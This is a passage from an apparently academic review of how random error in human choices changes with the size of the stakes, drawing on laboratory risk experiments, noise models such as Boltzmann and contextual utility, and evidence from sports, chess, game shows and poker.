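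### Adding the same amount to both options

These accounts agree about what happens when all payoffs grow in proportion, but not about what happens when both options improve by the same amount:

| Model | Every payoff ten times as large | The same large sum added to both options |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, fixed β and linear utility | Far fewer errors | No change |
| Noise proportional to the amount | No change | More errors |
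| Comparison complexity | No change | No change |
| Range adaptation, once the person has adapted | No change | No change |

If noise is proportional to the amount, adding 100 coins each to piles of 10 and 12 raises the error rate from about 20% to 47%, almost the same as guessing.

Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity*, tested the second column in three experiments. In the first two, people rated snacks or abstract pictures and then chose between pairs from the bottom, middle or top third of their own ratings. In the third, 70 people learned that colours along a rainbow were worth from 1 to 12 points, then chose between grids of coloured squares for money. The low-, middle- and high-value problems in this experiment had the same gaps between options and differed only in average value.

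In all three experiments, people chose faster between high-value options than between middle-value ones. They also tended to choose more accurately, although this difference was statistically significant in only two experiments. If noise grew with the amount, they should have done worst with the high-value pairs. When a message told them that a block of high-value choices was coming, they became more cautious, which suggests they weren't rushing because any option would do.

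The gain in accuracy has not held up as a general rule. Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, reanalysed 40 datasets, including those from Shevlin and colleagues. High-value choices were generally faster, but overall neither more nor less accurate. The exception was judging which of two lights or patches was brighter, where accuracy fell as both became brighter, as Weber's law predicts.

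Even a finding that average value has no effect counts against proportional noise as a general theory of choice, and against any model in which the same gap feels smaller between two good options than between two poor ones. It doesn't count against comparison complexity or range adaptation, because neither predicts such an effect.

Proportional noise is better supported in choices that involve numbers. Shevlin and colleagues did not find their effect in a separate study of numerical gambles, and when Pirrone and colleagues reanalyzed that study, they found lower accuracy at higher values. But across all seven numerical data sets, there was no reliable effect in either direction.

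Motivation may also hide some of the noise. Pirrone and Tsetsos suggested that valuable options make people try harder without making them more sensitive to value. In *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos* (2022), Shevlin and colleagues agreed that valuing options and deciding between them are separate processes. If extra effort cancelled out an increase in noise, accuracy would stay the same.

### Multiplying every payoff

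Shevlin and colleagues kept the gap constant while the average value rose, so their experiments did not test what happens when the gap grows in proportion to the average value. If β is fixed and utility is linear, the log odds of a correct choice grow in proportion to the payoffs, so errors almost disappear as the payoffs rise. If only relative differences matter, the odds stay the same and the average loss grows with the payoffs.

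If people adapt to the range of payoffs, the way the experimenter presents those payoffs can affect how error rates change with the stakes. People who see small and large payoffs in separate sessions have time to adjust and should err equally often in both. If the payoffs are mixed together, people may treat them all as one context. The differences between small payoffs then look tiny beside the full range, and errors become rarer as payoffs grow, much as a fixed β predicts. Khaw and colleagues mixed payoffs at random and found that choices hardly changed with the size of the sums, which favours proportional noise over this form of range adaptation.

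Results can also fall between the two predictions. We can write the logarithm of the odds as proportional to the payoff scale raised to a power. That power is 1 for a fixed β and 0 for the relative view. In Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves's simpler game, the odds of choosing option B over the inferior option C imply a power of about 0.09. Higher stakes did reduce errors, contrary to the pure relative view, but the result is much closer to that view's prediction than to the prediction of a fixed β.

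## Does one noise level fit both small and large payoffs?

That power of 0.09 comes from two options in one game, played for two sizes of prize. A fuller test is to fit a random-utility model to choices at several payoff scales and see how the noise changes. The fitted β might stay the same or shrink as the payoffs grow. The error rate might also fall at first and then level off, because people sometimes answer at random.

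### Error rates at several payoff scales

Suppose one option pays 50 cents more than another, each dollar is worth the same to the chooser, and β is 1 per dollar at the original payoffs. The three possibilities look like this as the payoffs grow:

| Payoff scale | Error rate if β stays the same | Error rate if β shrinks in proportion | Error rate if β stays the same, with 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
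| 1 | 38% | 38% | 39% |
| 4 | 12% | 38% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 38% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 38% | 5.0% |

As payoffs grow, the error rate falls steeply toward zero if β is constant. With lapses, it falls and then levels off at 5%. If β shrinks in proportion, the error rate stays the same. At 20 times the original payoffs, the average loss per choice is about 0.05 cents with a constant β, 50 cents with lapses, and $3.78 with a shrinking β.

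Two payoff scales are too few to distinguish lapses from a slight drop in β, since either could explain a fall in errors from 39% to 16%. The two explanations imply clearly different error rates only when the payoffs are much larger. At a scale of 20, the slightly lower β implies fewer than one error in 2,000, while the lapses imply one in 20.

### A menu of gambles at four payoff scales

The best-known data of this kind come from Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. They gave 212 people, mostly students, a menu of ten choices. In each one, the safer gamble paid either $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one paid either $3.85 or 10 cents. The chance of the higher prize was the same for both gambles and rose by a tenth with each row. These are six of the ten rows:

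| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff, safer gamble | Average payoff, riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

Someone who cares only about average earnings takes the safer gamble in the first four rows and then switches. A cautious person switches later, but everyone should have switched by row 10, where the choice is between a sure $2.00 and a sure $3.85. Holt and Laury paid people for one row, picked at random.

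Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. At the largest scale, the safer gamble paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one $346.50 or $9. Most people first made these choices for imaginary money and then for real money. To keep earlier winnings from affecting the choice, the experimenters asked people to give up their winnings from the small menu before playing the large one, and nobody refused.

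The average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 with the smallest real prizes to 6.0, 6.8 and 7.2 as the prizes grew. It stayed close to 5 at every scale when the prizes were imaginary. Six of the 18 people who played for the largest real prizes took the safer gamble in every row except the last.

Most of the rise in safe choices must come from people's attitudes to risk. Less noise could also produce a rise, because random errors pull the number of safe choices towards five out of ten and so make cautious people who choose carelessly at low stakes look less cautious. But to turn a true average of 7.2 into 5.2, people would have to get about 45% of the rows wrong, and nearly everyone would then have switched back and forth between the gambles. Only 28 of the 212 people ever switched back in the first small-stakes menu. Khaw and colleagues, who trace attitudes to risk to noisy perception,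 might still call some of the rise error.

A researcher who assumed that people care only about average payoffs would count every safe choice after the fourth as a mistake. The error rate would then appear to rise from at least 12% with the smallest prizes to at least 32% with the largest, even though people had only become more cautious.

### What the fitted noise means

To fit the choices, Holt and Laury combined a flexible utility curve with the rule

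P(safer gamble) = A^(1/μ) / (A^(1/μ) + B^(1/μ))

where A and B are the expected utilities of the safer and the riskier gamble, and μ is the noise. As Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, points out, this is the logit formula applied to the logarithms of the two values. The rule therefore depends on the ratio of A to B, not on the difference between them.

A single value of μ, 0.134, fitted the average choices at all four scales quite closely. This is closer to evidence against a constant β than for one, because a constant μ in Holt and Laury's model means a constant amount of relative noise. With μ at 0.134, someone who cares only about average earnings picks the wrong gamble in row 5 a third of the time, whether the prizes are a few dollars or a few hundred. A constant β per dollar that gave the same error rate with the small prizes would imply about one error in a million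 with prizes 20 times as large. However, Holt and Laury fitted μ to all four scales together and did not estimate it for each one, so their model assumes that relative noise is constant, and the good fit supports that assumption only indirectly.

The assumption fails in the last row. The fitted utility curve flattens at high amounts, so the ratio between the utilities of $346.50 and $180 is smaller than the ratio between those of $3.85 and $2.00. With Holt and Laury's estimates, their formula gives a 3% chance that someone takes a sure $2.00 over a sure $3.85, and a 20% chance that someone takes a sure $180 over a sure $346.50. It predicts that about 15 of the 187 people who played for the larger real prizes would make this mistake. None did, and the only two people who ever took the smaller sum were playing for hypothetical money.

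People evidently don't treat a choice between two sure sums as a noisy comparison of utilities. Row 10 involves no tradeoff, so Shubatt and Yang's measure of complexity predicts few errors there, whatever the size of the payoffs. The measure also suggests that no single μ, absolute or relative, can describe both the easy and the hard rows of the menu.

Some people chose the riskier gamble and then went back to the safer one in a later row. This inconsistency is a more direct sign of noise because it doesn't depend on a fitted curve. In the last small-stakes menu, 6.6% switched back, compared with about 5.5% when prizes were 50 or 90 times as large. The difference is small, but only 37 people played at those larger scales, so 5.5% is two people. Practice seems to have mattered more, since the proportion who switched back fell by half between the first and last small-stakes menus, which had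 the same prizes.

### The order of the tasks

Everyone in this experiment played for small prizes before large ones. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also called *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, argued that this order could have caused some of the change. Harrison had earlier criticised the auction experiments.

A follow-up experiment gave the menu to 178 students. Some made the choices only at ten times the original prizes, and the others played for the original prizes first. The researchers measured caution with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, ω, which is 0 for someone who cares only about average payoffs and 1 for someone with logarithmic utility. It was 0.37 with the small prizes. With the large prizes, it was 0.57 for students who saw only those and 0.74 for students who had played for the small ones first. The larger prizes therefore accounted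 for a little over half of the apparent effect of stakes, and the order accounted for the rest.

Holt and Laury replied with new data from 216 students. In their main comparison, each student saw only one menu, so order could not affect the results. Students who played for the original prizes made 5.7 safe choices on average, and those who played for 20 times as much made 6.7. With imaginary money, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7. The two teams disagree about how large the order effect is, but both found that higher real stakes make people more cautious.

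Harrison and colleagues also reported that 16% of students switched more than once with the small prizes and 10% did with the larger ones. That is a bigger drop than in Holt and Laury's data, but most of the students who played for the larger prizes had just practised on the small ones.

### Noise that depends on the range of prizes

Wilcox proposed a different kind of relative noise, called contextual utility. The idea comes from experiments in the 1950s in which people had to identify tones. They confused the same two tones more often when the experimenter also played others from a wider range. Wilcox suggested that people judge gambles in a similar way, against the best and worst prizes on offer:

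log odds of the better gamble = λ × (difference in expected utility) / (utility of the best prize − utility of the worst prize)

where λ sets how precise the person is.

Suppose utility is linear and λ is 10. Someone chooses between a sure $10 and a 60% chance of $20, which is worth $12 on average. The gap is $2 and the range is $20, so the log odds of choosing correctly are 10 × 2/20 = 1 and the error rate is 27%. If the gamble is instead a 6% chance of $200, it is still worth $12 on average, but the range is ten times as wide and the error rate rises to 48%. Under the Boltzmann model, the error rate would be the same for both gambles because the gap is the same. Multiplying every prize in the first choice by ten multiplies both the gap and the range by ten, so the error rate stays at 27%.

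Contextual utility and Holt and Laury's rule therefore both predict that multiplying every payoff by the same number won't change the error rate, at least when utility is a power function such as a square root. Their predictions differ when the same amount is added to every payoff. If utility is linear and every payoff rises by $100, Holt and Laury's rule predicts more errors, because the ratio of the options' expected utilities moves towards one. Contextual utility predicts no change, because the range of payoffs stays the same.

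Wilcox tested the models on choices that Hey and Orme had collected from 80 people in 1994. Each gamble used up to three of the prizes £0, £10, £20 and £30. Wilcox fitted the models to questions that included the £0 prize and used them to predict answers to questions that didn't. This is a hard test because people took the safer gamble 76% of the time when the £0 prize was included and only 38% of the time when it wasn't, although the probabilities were the same.

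Contextual utility predicted best. Compared with constant noise, it improved the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by as much as 113 points. Replacing expected utility theory with a more flexible theory of risk improved it by at most 21 points, even though economists have put far more work into theories of risk than into models of noise. Holt and Laury's ratio rule fitted the original answers significantly worse than any other model Wilcox tried.

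These results favour noise that adjusts to the context, but they come from a narrow span of payoffs. The difference between the best and worst prizes was either £20 or £30 in every question Wilcox used, so the model's prediction for much larger sums is an extrapolation. Wilcox concludes that experimenters who multiply the payoffs may do little to make people choose carefully. It may work better to narrow the range of prizes while keeping the difference between good and bad choices the same.

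### When noise looks like a taste for risk

Wilcox had started from a different problem. In the usual logit model, a more cautious person is not always more likely to take the safer gamble. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, working paper 2015, journal article 2018) proved that this problem is very general.

In their example, a gamble pays $1 with a probability of 90% and $60 with a probability of 10%, and the alternative is a sure $5. The utility of x dollars is x^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where ω is again the coefficient of relative risk aversion. With β equal to 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

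| Risk aversion, ω | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.19 | About 50% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

Up to an ω of 0.75, the formula predicts that more cautious people gamble less, as it should. Above 0.75, it predicts that they gamble more. A high ω flattens the utility curve, so the difference in utility between the two options shrinks while the noise stays the same size. The formula therefore predicts that extremely cautious people choose almost as if they didn't care which option they got.

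Apesteguia and Ballester showed that such a turning point exists for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier, whatever the distribution of the noise, as long as utility has one of the two standard forms. Larger payoffs make the problem worse by lowering the turning point, which in the example falls from 0.75 towards 0.19, the level at which the person is indifferent between the two options.

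A researcher who sees someone gamble a third of the time therefore can't tell from this choice alone whether ω is about 0.3 or 2. In data from 253 people, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated average risk aversion at 0.66 with the usual model and 0.75 with a model without the flaw. Among the most cautious people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, because the usual model counted some of their noise as willingness to take risks. Logit models of insurance choices may have the same problem, since the sums are large and many customers are cautious.

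The same flaw also means that a constant β doesn't always make errors rarer as payoffs grow. In the example, someone with an ω of 2 gambles 33% of the time. If every payoff is ten times as large, the formula gives 48%, because when ω is above 1, utility differences shrink as the sums grow.

For the same reason, a change in the fitted β may not reflect a change in noise. Wilcox fitted a logit model separately to each of 53 people who had each made 500 choices in Hey's experiment, and found that β rose almost perfectly regularly with risk aversion, ω. Each extra point of ω went with a β about 70 times as large. This happened because cautious people's flatter utility curves made the differences in utility smaller, so β had to grow to compensate, and not because those people were 70 times as careful. Since people also become more cautious as the stakes rise, a researcher who fits ω and β separately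 at each payoff scale could find a large change in β even if the noise in people's choices stayed the same.

Apesteguia and Ballester's solution is to put the noise into the person's taste. In a random-parameter model, ω varies from one choice to the next, and the person takes whichever option is best for the current value. In the example, someone gambles whenever ω falls below 0.19, so more cautious people always gamble less. Multiplying the payoffs leaves that threshold at 0.19, so error rates stay the same if tastes do. Because more money is better at every value of ω, nobody ever takes a sure $180 over a sure $346.50, as Holt and Laury observed. Apesteguia and Ballester object to contextual utility because it fixes the problem only for gambles with up to three different prizes.

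Belzil and Jagelka attribute some changes in noise to effort, which none of these models includes. A researcher who fits one of the models could therefore also mistake those changes for changes in risk aversion.

### Errors that remain when the choice is easy

Lapses, which economists call "trembles", show up most clearly in easy choices. Wilcox reports that in 2001 Moffatt and Peters found significant evidence of trembles even in experiments with no dominated options, such as Hey and Orme's. Wilcox included trembles too, partly because models without them do badly at predicting how often people choose dominated options.

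The last row of Holt and Laury's menu gives a rough upper limit on the lapse rate. With a 10% lapse rate, about 11 of the 212 people would have taken $2.00 over $3.85 in the first menu alone, and nobody did. The true rate in that row was probably below 3%. But the row was hard to get wrong because it came at the end of an orderly list, and Holt and Laury noticed that people often filled in the easy rows at the top and bottom first.

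In other tasks, many more errors remain. About 15% of Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves's players chose a dominated option in the simpler game even with $20 at stake. Most of them had probably misread the table or misunderstood the game rather than pressed a key at random. A person who misunderstands the game will make the same mistake again, so a model that treats these errors as random lapses will wrongly predict that each answer is independent of the last.

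AI researchers have also built a minimum error rate into their models of human judgement. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answered at random 10% of the time. The assumption was practical because raters took only three to five seconds to compare two clips, and the system adjusted its estimates of their preferences to make their answers as likely as possible. Suppose a rater slips and picks a clip that is worse by 10 units. In the plain Boltzmann formula with β at 1, the chance of that answer is about one in 22,000, so the system would have to change its estimates a great deal to fit that one answer. If 10% of answers are assumed to be random, the chance is about one in 20, and the slip has little effect on the estimates.

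Peri, Curry and colleagues (2021) fitted their floor to data in *PreferenceNet*. They wanted to teach an AI system to run advertising auctions that people would consider fair. They told 140 people that an auction was fair if it showed each advertisement to two groups at equal rates, then asked each person to judge 30 scenarios. People disagreed most about scenarios near the borderline. But some errors remained even far from it, where ordinary noise should have caused almost none. A floor of 15% matched the answers best.

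If 15% of answers to a yes-or-no question are wrong however easy it is, the lapse rate is 30%, three times what Christiano and colleagues assumed. Some of these errors may come from people who understood "equal rates" differently. The payoff gap here is the distance from a fairness threshold, not an amount of money, and participants earned $1.92 whatever they answered. The survey is good evidence that errors can persist on easy questions when nothing depends on the answer, but it can't show whether they would persist if something did.

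### Putting relative noise and lapses together

The fits don't support a constant β per dollar. Holt and Laury's choices and Hey and Orme's are both easier to explain if noise grows with the sums involved, though neither data set pins down how fast. A lapse rate is also necessary in many tasks, but it varies too much to carry over from one task to another. A formula that allows for both is

error rate = ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(log odds at the original payoffs × scale^p))

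where ε is the lapse rate, *scale* is the number that multiplies every payoff, and p is the power from the previous section, which is 1 for a constant β with linear utility and 0 for purely relative noise.

A rough example uses the power of 0.09 from Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves's game and assumes no lapses and an error rate of 27% at the original payoffs. Making the payoffs 100 times as large then lowers the error rate to 18%. Each error costs 100 times as much, so the average loss is 67 times as large.

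At that power, payoffs would have to be about 160,000 times as large for ordinary noise to cause errors only 5% of the time. A 10% lapse rate would therefore make little difference to a hard choice at any realistic stakes.

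## Do professionals err less when more is at stake?

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks. Professionals have practised for years and often compete for sums that few laboratories could pay. Sport and games are good places to test whether experience teaches people to take more care when more is at stake, because the records show exactly what each player did and what they stood to win or lose.

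Free throws and penalty kicks show whether professionals can perform as well as usual under pressure, while chess and poker show how well they make decisions.

### Free throws, putts and darts

A free throw in basketball is an unguarded shot from a fixed distance, so the task is the same whatever the score. Cao, Price and Stone found in 2011 that professionals shot 5% to 10% worse than normal in the final seconds of very close games. Hickman and Metz also found in 2015 that professional golfers were less likely to hole a putt on the last hole when more prize money depended on it.

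Results from tennis are less consistent. Pipke (2025), in *No evidence of first-mover advantage in a large sample of penalty shootouts*, cites a study by Cohen-Zada and colleagues which found that professional men consistently did worse under competitive pressure, while results for women were mixed. In weightlifting, Genakos and Pagliero found that competitors underperformed when ranked closer to the top, although they had more to gain.

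Darts is a particularly clean test because the target never moves and the opponent can't interfere. *Performance under pressure in skill tasks* (Ötting, Deutscher and colleagues, 2020) analysed 32,274 throws from almost a year of professional tournaments and found that players did neither worse nor better under pressure. *Incentives, performance and choking in darts* (Klein Teeselink, Potter van Loon and colleagues, 2019) compared throws within the same match that differed greatly in importance, using data from 29,381 matches. Amateur and youth players got considerably worse at decisive moments, but professionals seemed less susceptible.

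None of these studies found that professionals perform better when more is at stake. At best they perform as well as usual, perhaps because they are already trying as hard as they can.

### Penalty shootouts

When a knockout football match ends level, the teams take turns at penalty kicks. Each team has five, and if the score is still level, they continue with one each until only one scores. About three-quarters of kicks go in, so the team going second is often behind. If being behind makes players choke, the team going first should win more often.

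Apesteguia and Palacios-Huerta reported in 2010 that the team kicking first won about 60% of 129 penalty shootouts. When Kocher, Lenz and Sutter extended the sample to 540 in *Psychological Pressure in Competitive Environments* (2012), that share fell to about 53%, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant. In later studies, Rudi and colleagues found that the team kicking first won 55% of 1,623 shootouts, whereas Vollmer and colleagues found no significant advantage in 1,759.

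Pipke then collected 7,116 shootouts, and the team that kicked first had won 50.2% of them. The sample was large enough to rule out an advantage of more than 1.6 percentage points for either team. In about 74,000 kicks, players were no less likely to score when their team was behind or when the kick could decide the match.

van Ours and van Tuijl (2026), in *Performing under Pressure*, did find signs of choking in 59 seasons of the Dutch cup. In a sample of 2,680 kicks, players were about 20 percentage points less likely to score when a miss would lose the match. But teams tend to send their best kickers first, and kicks of this sort come late. When the researchers allowed for a kick's place in the order, the difference fell to about 10 points. In the seasons since 2008 it was about 6 points and no longer statistically significant. The first team's share of wins also fell, from 63% up to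 2007 to 53% afterwards.

It isn't clear that the size of the stakes caused even the earlier effect. Suppose every kick has a 75% chance of going in. Scoring the first kick of the shootout instead of missing it then raises a team's chance of winning by about 28 percentage points. Once both teams have taken five kicks and are level, the difference is 50 points for every kick, whichever team takes it. But only the second team's kick can end the match immediately, so only that team ever faces a kick it must score to avoid losing.

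In the Dutch data, the first team scored 71% of its kicks in this final phase and the second team 63%. There were only 127 kicks on each side, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it must come from facing immediate defeat, because both teams had the same amount at stake. Van Ours and van Tuijl also found no reliable drop in scoring on kicks that would win the match, which again suggests that the fear of losing matters more than how much depends on the kick.

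### How often chess players make costly mistakes

Researchers can measure errors in chess because computer programs called engines now play far better than any human. An engine gives every legal move a value in pawns, which shows how much a player lost by not choosing the best one. Players also have an Elo rating based on their results. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and the world's best are above 2500.

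Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, modelled the probability of each move from the value it loses. If a move is worse than the best one by δ, it receives a score of

y = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

The best move scores 1, and worse moves score closer to zero. The number s, called sensitivity, measures how well the player can tell slightly inferior moves from the best one, and a lower s means a better eye. The number c, called consistency, governs how reliably the player avoids clearly bad moves. The model then turns the scores into probabilities with the rule

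probability of a move = (probability of the best move)^(1/y)

and sets the probability of the best move so that they all add up to 1.

For example, suppose a player in a level position has only two legal moves. In the model that Regan and Haworth fitted to players rated 2600 (s = 0.089, c = 0.506), the player picks the worse move about 18% of the time if it loses half a pawn and 7% if it loses two pawns. A Boltzmann model that also gave 18% for half a pawn would give only about 0.2% for two pawns. For players rated 1600, Regan and Haworth's model gives 26% for half a pawn and 17% for two pawns.

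The model reproduced the play of real tournament players well at every level from 1600 to 2700. Players rated 2700 chose the engine's top move 56% of the time, compared with 43% for players rated 1600, whose average loss was about two and a half times as large.

In *London Calling* (2018), Regan tested the Boltzmann model itself on 10,289 moves from a strong 1883 tournament. Regan chose β so that the model matched how often the players found the best move, which was 47% of the time. The model then predicted an average loss of 0.145 pawns per move, but the actual average was 0.270. It also predicted that players would choose the second-best move 13.8% of the time, but they chose it 16.9% of the time. Adding a power like c to the Boltzmann formula corrected the average loss but made the prediction for the second-best move even worse.

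A version of Regan and Haworth's model fitted the same moves much better, though it predicted too many of the largest errors:

| Size of error | Number made | Number the model predicted |
|---|---|---|
| At least half a pawn | 675 | 709 |
| At least 1 pawn | 300 | 332 |
| At least 2 pawns | 114 | 142 |
| At least 4 pawns | 35 | 69 |

In chess, large errors are rarer than small ones, but the difference is much smaller than the Boltzmann model predicts. Each time the size of the error doubled, the number of errors fell by 56% to 69%. If it had fallen by exactly half each time, large errors would have done as much total damage as small ones.

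Chess players could make fewer large errors than small ones even if they thought equally hard about every move, because a move that gives away a queen is usually easier to recognise as bad than one that slightly weakens the pawns. So the lower rate of large errors doesn't show that players concentrate harder when a mistake would do more damage.

How much an error matters also depends on the position. An error that would halve a player's chances of winning a level game might only reduce them from 90% to 85% in a game that is nearly won. In more than 150,000 games, Regan and Haworth found that the average error per move, measured in pawns, grew as the position became more one-sided. Their adjustment for this implies that errors are about twice as large when one player is a pawn ahead as when the game is level.

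Players who care about winning rather than pawns would make larger errors in one-sided positions, because a pawn is less likely to change the result there. Regan and Haworth speculated instead that people judge differences in value relative to the overall advantage, much as Weber's law describes. A losing player may also set traps that an engine scores as mistakes. All three explanations predict the same pattern, so we can't tell from the pattern which is right.

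### Difficulty, skill and time

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied chess positions with at most six pieces on the board. Computers have solved these positions completely, so the study could identify errors without relying on an engine's choice of best move, which can be wrong. It defined a blunder as a move that turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss, assuming perfect play afterwards. The data covered 24.6 million decisions in these positions by amateurs playing online and 880,000 by top tournament players.

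The best predictor of a blunder was the share of legal moves that were blunders. The researchers trained a program on cases in which half of the players had blundered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 75% of the time when given information about the difficulty of the position, 55% when given only the players' ratings, and 53% when given only the time left on the clock. Adding ratings or time to the information about difficulty did not improve the predictions.

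A chess player's rating has less effect on how often they blunder than one might expect from how strongly ratings predict who wins. Players rated 2700 blundered more often when 90% of the available moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when only 30% were. When Anderson and colleagues compared decisions in exactly the same position, ratings were more useful and predicted 62% of cases correctly.

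A simple formula captured the effect of difficulty quite well:

blunder rate = b / (c × a + b)

Here a is the number of safe moves, b is the number of blunders, and c is how many times as likely the player is to choose any given safe move as any given blunder. (This c is unrelated to the one for consistency.) The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. With these values, the formula gives error rates of 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players when five of ten moves are blunders, and 38% and 8% when nine are, even though a blunder does just as much harm in both cases.

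This is what the Boltzmann model would predict if all blunders were equally bad, with c equal to exp(β × gap). But turning a win into a draw is less bad than losing the game, and Anderson and colleagues treat the two alike. Still, together with Regan's test, their results suggest that in chess the Boltzmann model describes how errors become more common when there are more bad options, but not how quickly errors decline as those options get worse.

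Extra time helped mainly when players were about to run out of it. In games where each player had three minutes in total, the blunder rate rose sharply in the last ten seconds or so but was nearly flat before that. Players also blundered more often on moves they had spent longer on, even when the position was the same. They probably took longer because they didn't know what to do, and blundered for the same reason.

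In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. They had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up, so these weren't deliberate sacrifices. The cause is more likely a bias than random error, since it would be strange for stronger players to make more random errors. The bias may come from a rule of thumb that experienced players have learned and that fails in these positions.

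### Do players blunder less in games that matter more?

All of this concerns how much is at stake on different moves within a game. There is much less evidence on whether a player makes fewer mistakes in a world championship than in a casual game. The top players in Anderson and colleagues' data blundered far less than the online amateurs, but they were also much better at chess and usually had more time.

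The closest evidence comes from chess matches in which two players play several games, alternating colors. White moves first and has a small advantage, so whoever has white in the first game is more likely to take the lead. González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta found in 2016 that this player won about 60% of matches, although both players had white equally often. They concluded that falling behind hurts performance, which would mean that people also choke on purely mental tasks.

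That would be an important result, but it is about who won, not how many blunders anyone made. A player who is behind may reasonably take risks that usually fail. Apesteguia and Palacios-Huerta first reported the same 60% figure for penalty shootouts, where it disappeared in a much larger sample.

To answer the question properly, researchers would need to compare equally strong players in equally difficult positions, with the same time to think, in games that differ only in importance. Chess databases are large enough for this comparison, but none of these studies makes it.

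### Television games with large prizes

Game shows offer ordinary people prizes far too expensive for an experiment. In *Deal or No Deal*, a contestant owns a closed case containing an unknown sum of money. The contestant opens other cases to rule out the sums inside them, and a "banker" repeatedly offers to buy the contestant's case. Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) studied 151 contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, where the top prizes ranged from hundreds of thousands of euros to several million.

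Contestants took more risks after very bad or very good luck with the opened cases, even though only the remaining sums should have mattered. In classroom versions of the game, students behaved much the same whether the average prize was about €40 or €400. This supports the view that people judge sums relative to others in the same game. But whether to accept an offer depends on a person's attitude to risk, so we can't calculate an error rate from these choices.

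*The Price Is Right* includes a game in which the best choice is known. Three contestants take turns spinning a wheel marked with multiples of 5 up to 100. After one spin, each can stop or spin again and add the two numbers. Whoever gets closest to 100 without going over has a chance to win prizes that were worth about $30,000 in recent seasons. Contestants who score exactly 100 also win smaller cash prizes.

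The first contestant should spin again with anything below 70. With 65, a second spin will go over 100 nearly two times in three, but if the contestant stops, each of the two opponents has a good chance of beating that score. In *High-stakes failures of backward induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues analysed 10,071 games from more than 40 years of the show. First contestants made the right choice 93% of the time, largely because most of the choices were easy. When their first spin was near 70, they were right only 73% of the time.

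Almost all their errors were stopping when they should have spun again. A little over half of the first contestants who spun 60 or 65 made this mistake. With a $30,000 prize and the later bonuses, stopping at 65 cost them $393 on average and stopping at 60 cost them $1,189.

The researchers fitted a Boltzmann model to these choices and found a β of about 1.4 per $1,000. At that value, the model predicts that about 37% of contestants would stop at 65 and 16% at 60. The actual figures were 25 to 30 percentage points higher, so random noise explained only part of the early stopping. The researchers first considered whether contestants dislike knocking themselves out by going over 100. This explained many of the first contestants' errors, but it wrongly predicted that second contestants would also stop too soon.

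A better explanation was that many first contestants tried only to beat the next contestant and forgot about the third. Klein Teeselink and colleagues estimated that 41% of choices were made this way. This mistake makes no difference to the second contestant, who has only one opponent left to spin, and second contestants' errors were much more evenly balanced. As in the mammography problem, people were solving the wrong problem, even with a large prize at stake.

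Estimates of β from small stakes can also fail badly at large ones. In Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves's simpler game, choices between options B and C with $20 at stake imply a β of about 0.6 per dollar, compared with about 0.0014 for *The Price Is Right*, which is roughly 400 times smaller. The tasks and people were very different, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But the β from the $20 game would predict that practically nobody makes a mistake that costs $393.

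Contestants did improve over the years. When Klein Teeselink and colleagues divided the seasons into four periods, the share of choices that ignored the third contestant fell from 65% in the first period to 18% in the last. Contestants play this game only once, so they must have learned from watching others or reading about the best strategy. Larger stakes probably don't explain the improvement, because the average showcase grew only slightly faster than inflation over those years.

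### Poker after a win or a loss

Poker players call the reckless play that often follows a bad loss "tilt". If β measures how carefully someone chooses, tilt should lower it. Haaf, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Rational AI*, tested this with 10,000 hands played between professionals and Pluribus, an AI program that beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. They fitted a Boltzmann model with risk aversion to 49,665 decisions by the professionals to fold or stay in at the start of a hand.

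After both wins and losses, the fitted β fell and the professionals became more willing to take risks. A fixed β can't explain this, because the result of the last hand shouldn't affect how accurately someone plays the next one. The players also began every hand with a fresh stack of chips and didn't take home their winnings, so they had nothing to win back.

However, there are good reasons to doubt that the players became less careful. The researchers had to estimate each hand's chance of winning, and their estimates predicted the result correctly only 58% of the time. By a simpler measure, how often their decisions matched the fitted model's recommendation, the professionals did slightly better after a win or a loss. They folded more often, and most hands are worth folding.

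Pluribus has no emotions, but its fitted values changed too. After a loss, its β rose sixfold and its risk aversion rose to two and a half times its usual level. After a win, both fell slightly. For both the program and the professionals, risk aversion and β moved in the same direction every time. Wilcox had found the same link in laboratory choices, so some of the apparent tilt may also come from the shape of the utility curve.

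Even if the effect is real, it depends on what happened in the previous hand, not on how much money was at stake in the next one. But it suggests β can change from minute to minute in the same person doing the same task.

### Selection, practice and stronger opponents

People who regularly fail at decisive moments are less likely to have a professional career, and teams pay for the ability to cope with pressure. Dietl and colleagues found that basketball players who did well in the final minutes of close games earned higher salaries. The difference between amateur and professional darts players could come from this selection, from practice, or from both. If selection is the main reason, more experience would not make an ordinary person as steady as a professional.

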